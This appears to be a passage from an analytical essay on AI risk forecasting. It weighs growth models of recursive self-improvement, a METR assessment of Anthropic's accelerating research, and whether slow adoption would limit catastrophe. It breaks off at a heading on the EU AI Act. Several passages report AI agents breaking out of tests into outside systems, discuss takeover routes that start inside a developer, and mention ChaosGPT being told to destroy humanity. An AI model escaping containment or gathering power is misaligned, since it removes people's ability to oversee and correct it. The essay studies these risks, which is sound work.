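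Both sides agree that AI already helps its developers, but they disagree sharply about whether that help will compound. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is hard to defend unless AI research is about to get much faster. Someone who expects limited impact can accept every benchmark result of 2026 and still expect decades of gradual adjustment, as long as people continue to set the pace of research.

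### A simple growth model

Economists have studied for decades how research builds on earlier research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard model of innovation to AI. A simple version has two equations:

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

R = L^α · K^(1−α)

Here c is a constant, and the other symbols have these meanings:

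- S is software efficiency, or how much AI ability developers get from a given amount of compute. If S doubles, they can train an equally capable model with half as much. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026.
- R is research effort, which combines labour and compute.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI supply it.
- K is experimental compute, which researchers use to test their ideas.
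- α is how much labour matters relative to compute. If α is 0.55, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 46%.
- λ is how strongly extra effort speeds up discovery. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S slows growth by 29% unless research effort rises.

In the past, L grew only when companies hired more people. If AI does the research, a developer that halves the compute each AI worker needs can run twice as many, so L grows in proportion to S. If K stays fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to S^(αλ − β). Growth accelerates only if αλ exceeds β, that is, if the extra AI labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If αλ is less than β, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

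The table shows some examples in which α is 0.55 and λ is 1. The values of β are invented.

| Assumptions | β | Growth is proportional to | Effect of each doubling of S on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute fixed, ideas get harder slowly | 0.4 | S^0.15 | 11% faster |
| Compute fixed, ideas get harder quickly | 0.7 | S^(−0.15) | 10% slower |
| Compute grows in proportion to S, ideas get harder quickly | 0.7 | S^0.3 | 23% faster |
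| Compute fixed, labour cannot replace it, ideas get harder slowly | 0.4 | S^(−0.4) | 24% slower |

The last row drops the assumption, implied by the formula for R, that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A million AI researchers without chips to run experiments could only guess which of their ideas work. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both labour and compute, then once labour is plentiful, R depends on K alone and extra AI workers add nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

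Acceleration can also be modest. In the first row, if the first doubling of S takes a year, the second takes about eleven months. A 32-fold improvement takes 4.1 years, compared with five at a constant rate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a real developer comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how the evaluators worked. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

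The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When the team included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the two figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

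METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025. AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

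Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The 1.9 and 80% figures both concern only well-specified tasks. METR could describe the data behind the 1.9 figure, but the 80% figure is a judgement that outsiders can't check.

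Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when the data included models that Anthropic used internally. Outsiders who track public releases may therefore notice self-improvement late.

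### How a doubling could imply a tenfold speed-up

If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI may be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the speedup is about tenfold. She works for METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If the two had been contributing equally, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 1 + 1 becomes 3 + 1. If software had been contributing two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
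2. Better software requires experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so α is 0.5. If experimental compute has not grown any faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that the speed-up must be about tenfold.

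She uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that researchers work as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. That would help much more than having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The second step is the most fragile. If α is 0.7 instead of 0.5, making software progress two to three times as fast requires only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour, roughly half of Cotra's answer. The growth model therefore matters here too.

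Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, close to her own figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A study of early-2025 tools found that AI made experienced software developers less productive. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from an earlier model, Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold speed-up of all their work was very unlikely. In a wider survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2.

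Records of engineers' code output are less subjective. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code were as good as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output under every model he tried. A more than twofold speed-up is therefore fairly well supported, but the evidence for a tenfold one is much weaker.

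### How much credit research compute deserves

Cotra's second step assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old trend. The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely. If AI makes researchers k times as productive, they have k times as many ideas to test, so their employer has a strong incentive to give them k times as much compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

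He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting progress and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaves the remaining 20% unexplained.

The same formula lowers Cotra's estimate. When labour and compute both rise k-fold, software progress rises by k^0.55 × k^0.45, which equals k. For software to improve two to three times as fast, researchers then need to be only two to three times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a model's final training is separate from the experiments that precede it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs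 used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is the cost of compute. A company that wants more of it for experiments must buy scarce chips or divert them from training and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports Tadepalli's answer that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. One Anthropic researcher interviewed by METR described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that the company had reason to supply more compute.

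If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still indirectly caused the whole acceleration. How much of the acceleration is credited to labour and how much to compute matters mainly for predicting what happens next. With fixed compute, growth accelerates only if αλ exceeds β, whereas if compute grows along with AI labour, λ alone has to exceed β, which is easier. Tadepalli concludes that regulators could slow AI progress by restricting research compute. That would work less well if nearly all the progress came from labour.

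Anthropic has the data that would settle most of this, which is how much compute it used for experiments each month before and after October 2025, excluding final training runs and customers' use. If Tadepalli is right, experimental compute should now be roughly two to three times what the earlier trend predicts. If it is still on that trend, his argument fails and Cotra's larger figure becomes more plausible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making compute allocation public, but figures from a single point in time would not show the change.

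The value of α is also missing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to see which makes more difference. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether AI can choose the right experiments

A laboratory short of compute can get more from it by choosing better experiments. Researchers call this skill "taste", and if AI lacks it, people will remain a bottleneck however much code AI can write. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared its models' AI research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

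In the growth model, an AI that chose experiments well enough to get twice as much from each chip would have the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Research effort would rise by about 37% if compute has the exponent in Greenblatt's formula. Because such an AI would substitute for compute, a shortage of chips would limit research less than it seems to.

Anthropic was testing its own models, so the result deserves some caution. Original research also takes more than choosing well at a single decision, and the agents in the CRUX experiment did badly over a whole project.

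METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tried to measure the contribution of better models more directly. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and they had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking people how much faster they feel. But a computer can easily measure the results of this task, and large gains are most likely on that kind of work.

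### Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if companies added no more people or compute. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists that includes two METR researchers, studied what conditions would produce one. They start with the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

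That is not enough in the simple model, because if λ equals β, αλ is below β whenever compute matters at all. But AI workers become more capable as well as cheaper, so their labour could grow faster than S. If α is 0.55, each doubling of software efficiency would have to multiply effective labour by about 3.5 to keep growth from slowing.

The economists express the threshold in points on the ECI. A 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency has historically added about 6.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15% a point. To estimate the actual increase per point, the economists compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which over 16 points is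 about 9% a point. That is below the threshold, even though the economists think fourfold is very likely too high.

This is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but the calculation is rough. Estimates of software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the true figure is tenfold and everything else stays the same, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. An average over 16 points also hides the trend. Anthropic's staff have since gone from reporting a fourfold speed-up to reporting a twelvefold one, so even if both numbers are inflated, each recent point has probably been worth more than the early ones.

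In a July note on this work, METR (2026) called the estimates a loose first draft and said that the most uncertain link was the extent to which better models speed up software progress. It found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Forecasters had been more confident of a modest outcome. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A near-doubling at one company within about a year doesn't meet that standard, but it makes both probabilities look low.

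### Why faster research need not become an explosion

In the growth model, AI could do all the research and still make slower progress each year if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too certain when he wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

A real acceleration can also reach a limit. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that stage to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some software also has little room left to improve. A program that already gets 50% of a chip's maximum performance can improve by a factor of two at most. Other improvements help only in larger training runs, so software progress could stall if training compute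 stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, mostly confined to verifiable tasks, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. That would leave much of the economy at its old pace, which fits the limited-impact forecast. A narrow acceleration would offer less protection against misuse or a takeover by hacking, because a break-in also has a clear test of success.

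One year of fast progress is therefore weak evidence about the next ten. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if enough additional work is done. For recursive self-improvement, it requires the gains to continue across a sequence of systems, each of which helps build the next. METR's assessment covers one year at one company, in which people still directed the most important work. Evidence for an explosion would be several successive generations of models, each taking less time to arrive or improving by more than the one before, without a matching rise in compute and staff.

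Revenue could also keep the acceleration going. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. This loop doesn't need AI to do any research, but it takes longer because companies have to build data centres and find customers.

### Why it need not become a catastrophe

Faster AI development does not by itself cause harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A catastrophe would also require misalignment or misuse that was not corrected in time.

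Speed mainly affects whether people correct failures in time. Faster progress alone raised Carlsmith's total to 8.9%, while the probability of disempowerment stayed at 40%. If the faster pace also left people less time to learn from failures and raised that 40% to 60% (an invented figure), the total would be about 13%. People who think a fast acceleration is dangerous are mostly claiming that it raises the probability of disempowerment.

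AI could also speed up safety research. If work on alignment and monitoring accelerated as much as work on capabilities, people would have less calendar time but about as much safety research done by the time a dangerous system arrived. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks makes equal acceleration less likely, because it is easier to check a benchmark score than a model's real aims. The balance also depends on how much compute companies give each kind of research. METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

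## Whether slow adoption would limit the harm

AI research can speed up without hospitals, courts and factories changing how they work. Many people who forecast limited impact find this reassuring. If AI can do serious harm only after it has spread through the economy, slow adoption would give people years to notice and fix problems, however fast research advanced.

### Four stages at four speeds

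The fullest statement of this argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread as gradually as electricity and the internet did and remain a tool under people's control. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay list the stages between a new method and its effects, with a way to measure each stage and the main things that slow it down.

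| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation, or making products | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliable models, and the work of turning a model into a product |
| Adoption by people and firms | Surveys | Time to learn, and worries about safety |
| Diffusion through society | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

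A jump in benchmark scores is therefore direct evidence only about invention.

The essay is most persuasive about uses in which mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped to compile about 50 cases of machine learning being used to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations avoid complex models for such work partly because nobody can test them in every situation in which they will be used. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

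Caution of this kind can slow invention too, because many products improve only through use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, compares two systems that learned by practising. AlphaZero played chess against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Waymo's driverless cars took about two decades to develop, because engineers had to test each version on real roads and could expand the trials only when it was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the most valuable knowledge to come from slow, real-world trials, as it did with driving. Drug trials and economic policies take time to show results, and societies won't allow experiments on people at the speed of a computer.

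They argue that commercial incentives will lead firms to keep AI under control. Because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", they expect firms to keep people in charge of setting tasks and checking results, and this work to make up a growing share of human jobs. They also expect companies to monitor AI systems, fit them with automatic cut-offs, restrict their access and use simpler, more trusted AI to supervise them.

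### What would prove the framework wrong

Interest in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that one weak release should not have persuaded anyone of their view. They had never predicted that AI would stop improving, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 are not evidence against their view either.

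The guide also separates two arguments that readers tend to accept or reject together. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems without aligning them first, which the pair say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Surveys of AI use provide evidence only about the economic argument. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence about the safety argument, and they count against it because two leading developers failed to contain agents in their own tests.

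Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system, where a better design can't remove them. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan gave this exception more prominence in a July 2026 talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), where he called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. He takes that possibility seriously, but he doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

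Someone who waits for a discontinuity before giving up the framework could wait too long. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, doesn't predict one. Its mid-2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, points out that even explosive growth is smooth if you look at it closely enough. METR found that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace, which is a large change without an obvious break.

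### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI does a share f of the work in a project s times faster, and the rest takes as long as it did before. The whole project then speeds up by this factor:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about spreading a calculation over many processors. As shares of the original total time, the unchanged work takes 1 − f and the faster work now takes f/s.

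If AI does nine-tenths of the work (f = 0.9) 100 times faster (s = 100), the overall speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. A ten-year project would take about 13 months, with 12 of them spent on the tenth of the work that AI does not speed up. Making the AI ten times faster again would raise the overall speedup only to 9.9, and even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 1/(1 − f), which here is 10.

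The maximum speedup is much lower when AI does less of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of a project in which engineers spend a fifth of their time producing a candidate design. Producing the design 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235.

But the remaining work may change. The next table holds f at 0.9 and s at 100 and varies only what happens to that last tenth.

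| What happens to the remaining tenth | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| It doubles, because people have to check AI's work | 4.8 |
| Nothing | 9.2 |
| The firm reorganises and halves it | 17 |
| AI does nine-tenths of it, 100 times faster | 50 |
| AI does all of it, 100 times faster | 100 |

Most of the gain from automation comes at the end. A firm could automate nine-tenths of its work and stay at about nine times its old speed for years, then become several times faster again when it redesigned or automated the rest. Something similar happened when factories adopted electricity. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big improvements came after they rearranged their factories around many small motors. Organisations usually need years to make such changes, but this history gives little reason to expect steady progress.

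People may also use faster tools to attempt more. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work with AI. It also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that when computers get faster, people often give them larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The paper's formula doesn't count that extra work.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists have built the same idea into models of growth. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, every task is essential, so total output can never exceed what the scarcest task, or "weak link", allows. By their estimates, improving machines helps much less than using machines for more tasks. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they estimate, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with continued improvements to existing kinds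 of machine.

In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, compared with the roughly 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that hold back output.

These dates are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They also assume a fixed set of tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this assumption and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the economists' fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti's model can represent a new way of tilling soil, because the task is still tilling, but a company designed around AI might drop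 some tasks altogether. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links.

In the economists' fast scenario, growth explodes before 2070, and many catastrophe forecasts run to 2070 or 2100. Weak links alone therefore don't rule out a transformed economy within the period those forecasts cover.

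### Wide use and shallow use

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest estimate comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the bureau's figures, which rose from 17.3% of businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by about the end of 2029.

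Comparisons of the U.S. Census Bureau's AI adoption figures with earlier years are unreliable because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and then it broadened the question to any business function (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 40% said yes to the new one in October 2026, but much of that increase comes from the wording. Since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and this change could distort the next figures.

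Higher estimates come from different groups of businesses and looser definitions. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI in September, but the underlying figure, 55.9%, covers only businesses whose payments appear in data from the finance company Ramp (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten people said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

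Wide use shows that people have access to AI and have tried it, while deep use means they have changed how they work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

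Those answers are consistent with each other. If AI doubled an executive's output during 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, output for the whole week would rise by only about 4%, which few people would notice. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

Other measures of depth are also low. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Those figures are from 2024 and 2025, so use may have deepened since. Deep use is also concentrated in the technology sector. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large companies by what they tell investors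 about AI, and technology firms made up 67% of those with the highest scores. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which small businesses mostly used AI for general productivity and marketing copy. Only 15% used it for coding, one of the things AI does best.

Chatbots have spread much faster. Sarma and colleagues note that people who expect rapid diffusion often cite ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in its first two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that curious people will try anything that gets enough publicity, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. They also point out that ChatGPT needed about another year to double its users to 200 million. That slowdown did not last, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, though a person can count as a weekly user after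 asking a single question.

Surveys of doctors show how easily each side can find a statistic that supports its view. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up only one percentage point from 2023. The surveys counted different things, and neither shows how often AI changed what a doctor did.

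The economic data weakly favour the slow-adoption argument. Sarma and colleagues note that weak effects across the economy could mean slow integration or the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before they see the benefits. AI agents also could not do a day's work for most of the three years that the executives looked back on. At the end of 2026, adoption is widespread but shallow, and it is rising quickly.

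### Robotaxis and other high-stakes uses

Driverless taxis are a good test of whether safety concerns slow adoption even after the technology works. In October 2025, a Waymo car allegedly ran over a well-loved San Francisco cat. Waymo's cars drive far better than people, but Semafor took the public reaction as a sign that this is nowhere near good enough.

Driverless cars have also spread slowly. When Second Thoughts discussed the essay, Waymo did not yet offer rides on freeways or in snow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts expect driverless cars to remain limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure needs and opposition from regulators.

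The same report shows that adoption speed varies widely between sectors. Most software developers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. So the essay describes high-stakes public uses well but is a poor guide to how fast programmers, including those who build AI, will adopt new tools.

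### Catastrophes that need no diffusion

Slow average adoption would do little to limit the harm if the danger comes from the fastest adopters. The AI Futures Project gives this as its main reply to the claim that AI will spread slowly. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the adopters that matter most, and cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

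AI companies face the fewest barriers to adopting AI. They know the technology, need no regulator's approval to use it in their own offices, and gain a great deal from using it early. At Anthropic, adoption in coding took a few years rather than decades. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, copied snippets from chatbots until 2025, and then used agents that could write and edit entire files.

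This internal deployment is the most serious gap in the slow-adoption argument. A developer's strongest models may write code, run experiments and help train their successors before any customer sees them. If such a model were badly misaligned, surveys of business use would not reveal it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also still in testing. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed feared that automated AI research would outpace people's ability to understand or control AI. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, so they knew how such companies use AI, but the group as a whole is not a cross-section of the field.

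Commercial incentives to keep AI under control may be weaker inside these companies than elsewhere. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the essay, argues that a company in a race will tolerate errors to move faster, even if it cares about safety, because its staff may believe that the safest outcome is for them to win. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool isn't under that kind of pressure.

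Theft and open release remove the incentive altogether. People who want to do harm can run a stolen or publicly downloadable model without the developer's monitoring. In 2023 an anonymous programmer told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It achieved little beyond posting on Twitter, but the attempt shows that some people will try this without a business reason. The same reply considers biological weapons the most concrete danger, because AI would only have to reduce the skill that a human attacker needs.

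Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. A car factory needs every part to arrive, so a saboteur can halt production by stopping just one. An AI that is superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else would add less to growth than its coding ability suggests, but it could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

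### Turning capability into power

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence is not the same as power. Modern people are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but have far more control over their surroundings, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. By the same reasoning, a brilliant AI on a company's computers would still need money, equipment, access to other systems and time before it could threaten humanity.

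The speed-up formula applies to attackers as well. Suppose making a biological weapon takes half planning and problem-solving and half laboratory work, measured by time. AI that did the planning and problem-solving 100 times faster would make the whole project only about twice as fast. If 99% of a cyberattack consists of work on a computer, the same AI would make it about 50 times as fast. Both shares are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of attack is real, and it helps explain why novices with chatbots got no further in the virus-production trial while agents got into real companies' computers. The formula measures only speed, so it leaves out the danger that AI might enable an attacker to complete a step they could never have managed alone.

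The reply is less convincing for a takeover that starts inside a developer. AI agents there already have compute, and in 2026 some got into outside systems through misconfigured tests. The agents would still lack control over power stations, chip factories and armies. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to overcome such obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to remove bureaucratic delays. Nobody can test that yet, but some of the essay's assumptions about the limits of AI have held up poorly. The essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions.

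An AI's need for resources and access protects people well against systems like today's, but it may not protect them against superintelligence. It helps only if people notice the danger and act while the AI is still gathering what it needs. Outsiders may learn late that a developer's internal models have improved, so part of that time could pass before anyone knew there was a problem.

### Which routes slow adoption would hold back

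The protection that slow adoption offers depends on how far AI must spread before the harm is possible.

| Route to catastrophe | Where AI must first be in use | Effect of slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of human influence | Most firms and public bodies | Delays it, perhaps by decades |
| Failure of AI that runs vital services | Power grids, hospitals, banks | Large, because operators can learn from small failures |
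| Seizure of power by a small group | Armed forces, police, key ministries | Moderate, because these may adopt AI faster than the economy does |
| Takeover that starts inside a developer | The developer's own computers | Small at first, but leaves fewer automated systems to seize later |
| Cyberattack by a few people | The attackers' computers | Little or none |
| Biological attack by a few people | The attackers' computers | Little or none, since the main obstacles are skill and materials |

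Slow adoption can even increase the danger from cyberattacks. Attackers can start using a new model on the day they get it, while a hospital may take years to approve AI tools that would find and fix the flaws in its software.

A forecaster can use the same division to adjust an estimate. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe by 2045 at 6%, a third of it from routes that require wide adoption, and slow adoption would prevent three-quarters of that third, the total falls to 4.5%. If two-thirds of the risk came from those routes, the total would fall to 3%. Slow adoption alone would have to prevent more than nine-tenths of the risk to bring 6% down to 0.5%, including most of the risk from misuse and from AI companies' own systems. A sceptic whose estimate is that low needs another reason for it, such as doubt that anyone will build superintelligence or confidence that governments and companies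 will control what happens inside the laboratories.

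## Whether laws and industry agreements would prevent a catastrophe

Slow adoption gives the least protection inside AI companies, so a low estimate of the risk has to depend partly on laws, treaties and the companies' own promises. Four tests help judge whether a particular rule would prevent a catastrophe.

1. Coverage. Does the rule apply to the activity that could cause the harm, such as testing or using a model that the company has not released?
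2. Timing. Does it apply before the harm happens? A fine for a catastrophe comes too late, except as a deterrent.
3. Enforcement. Can someone outside the company discover a violation and stop it?
4. Reach. Does it bind the developers who matter, including those abroad?

A rule can do fairly well on every test and still leave much of the risk. Suppose a law covers 80% of the risk, applies in time to 80% of that, and also scores 80% on both enforcement and reach. It would prevent 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the risk, lowering a 6% estimate to about 3.5%. To lower the estimate to 0.5%, the law would have to score about 98% on each test.

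### The EU AI Act

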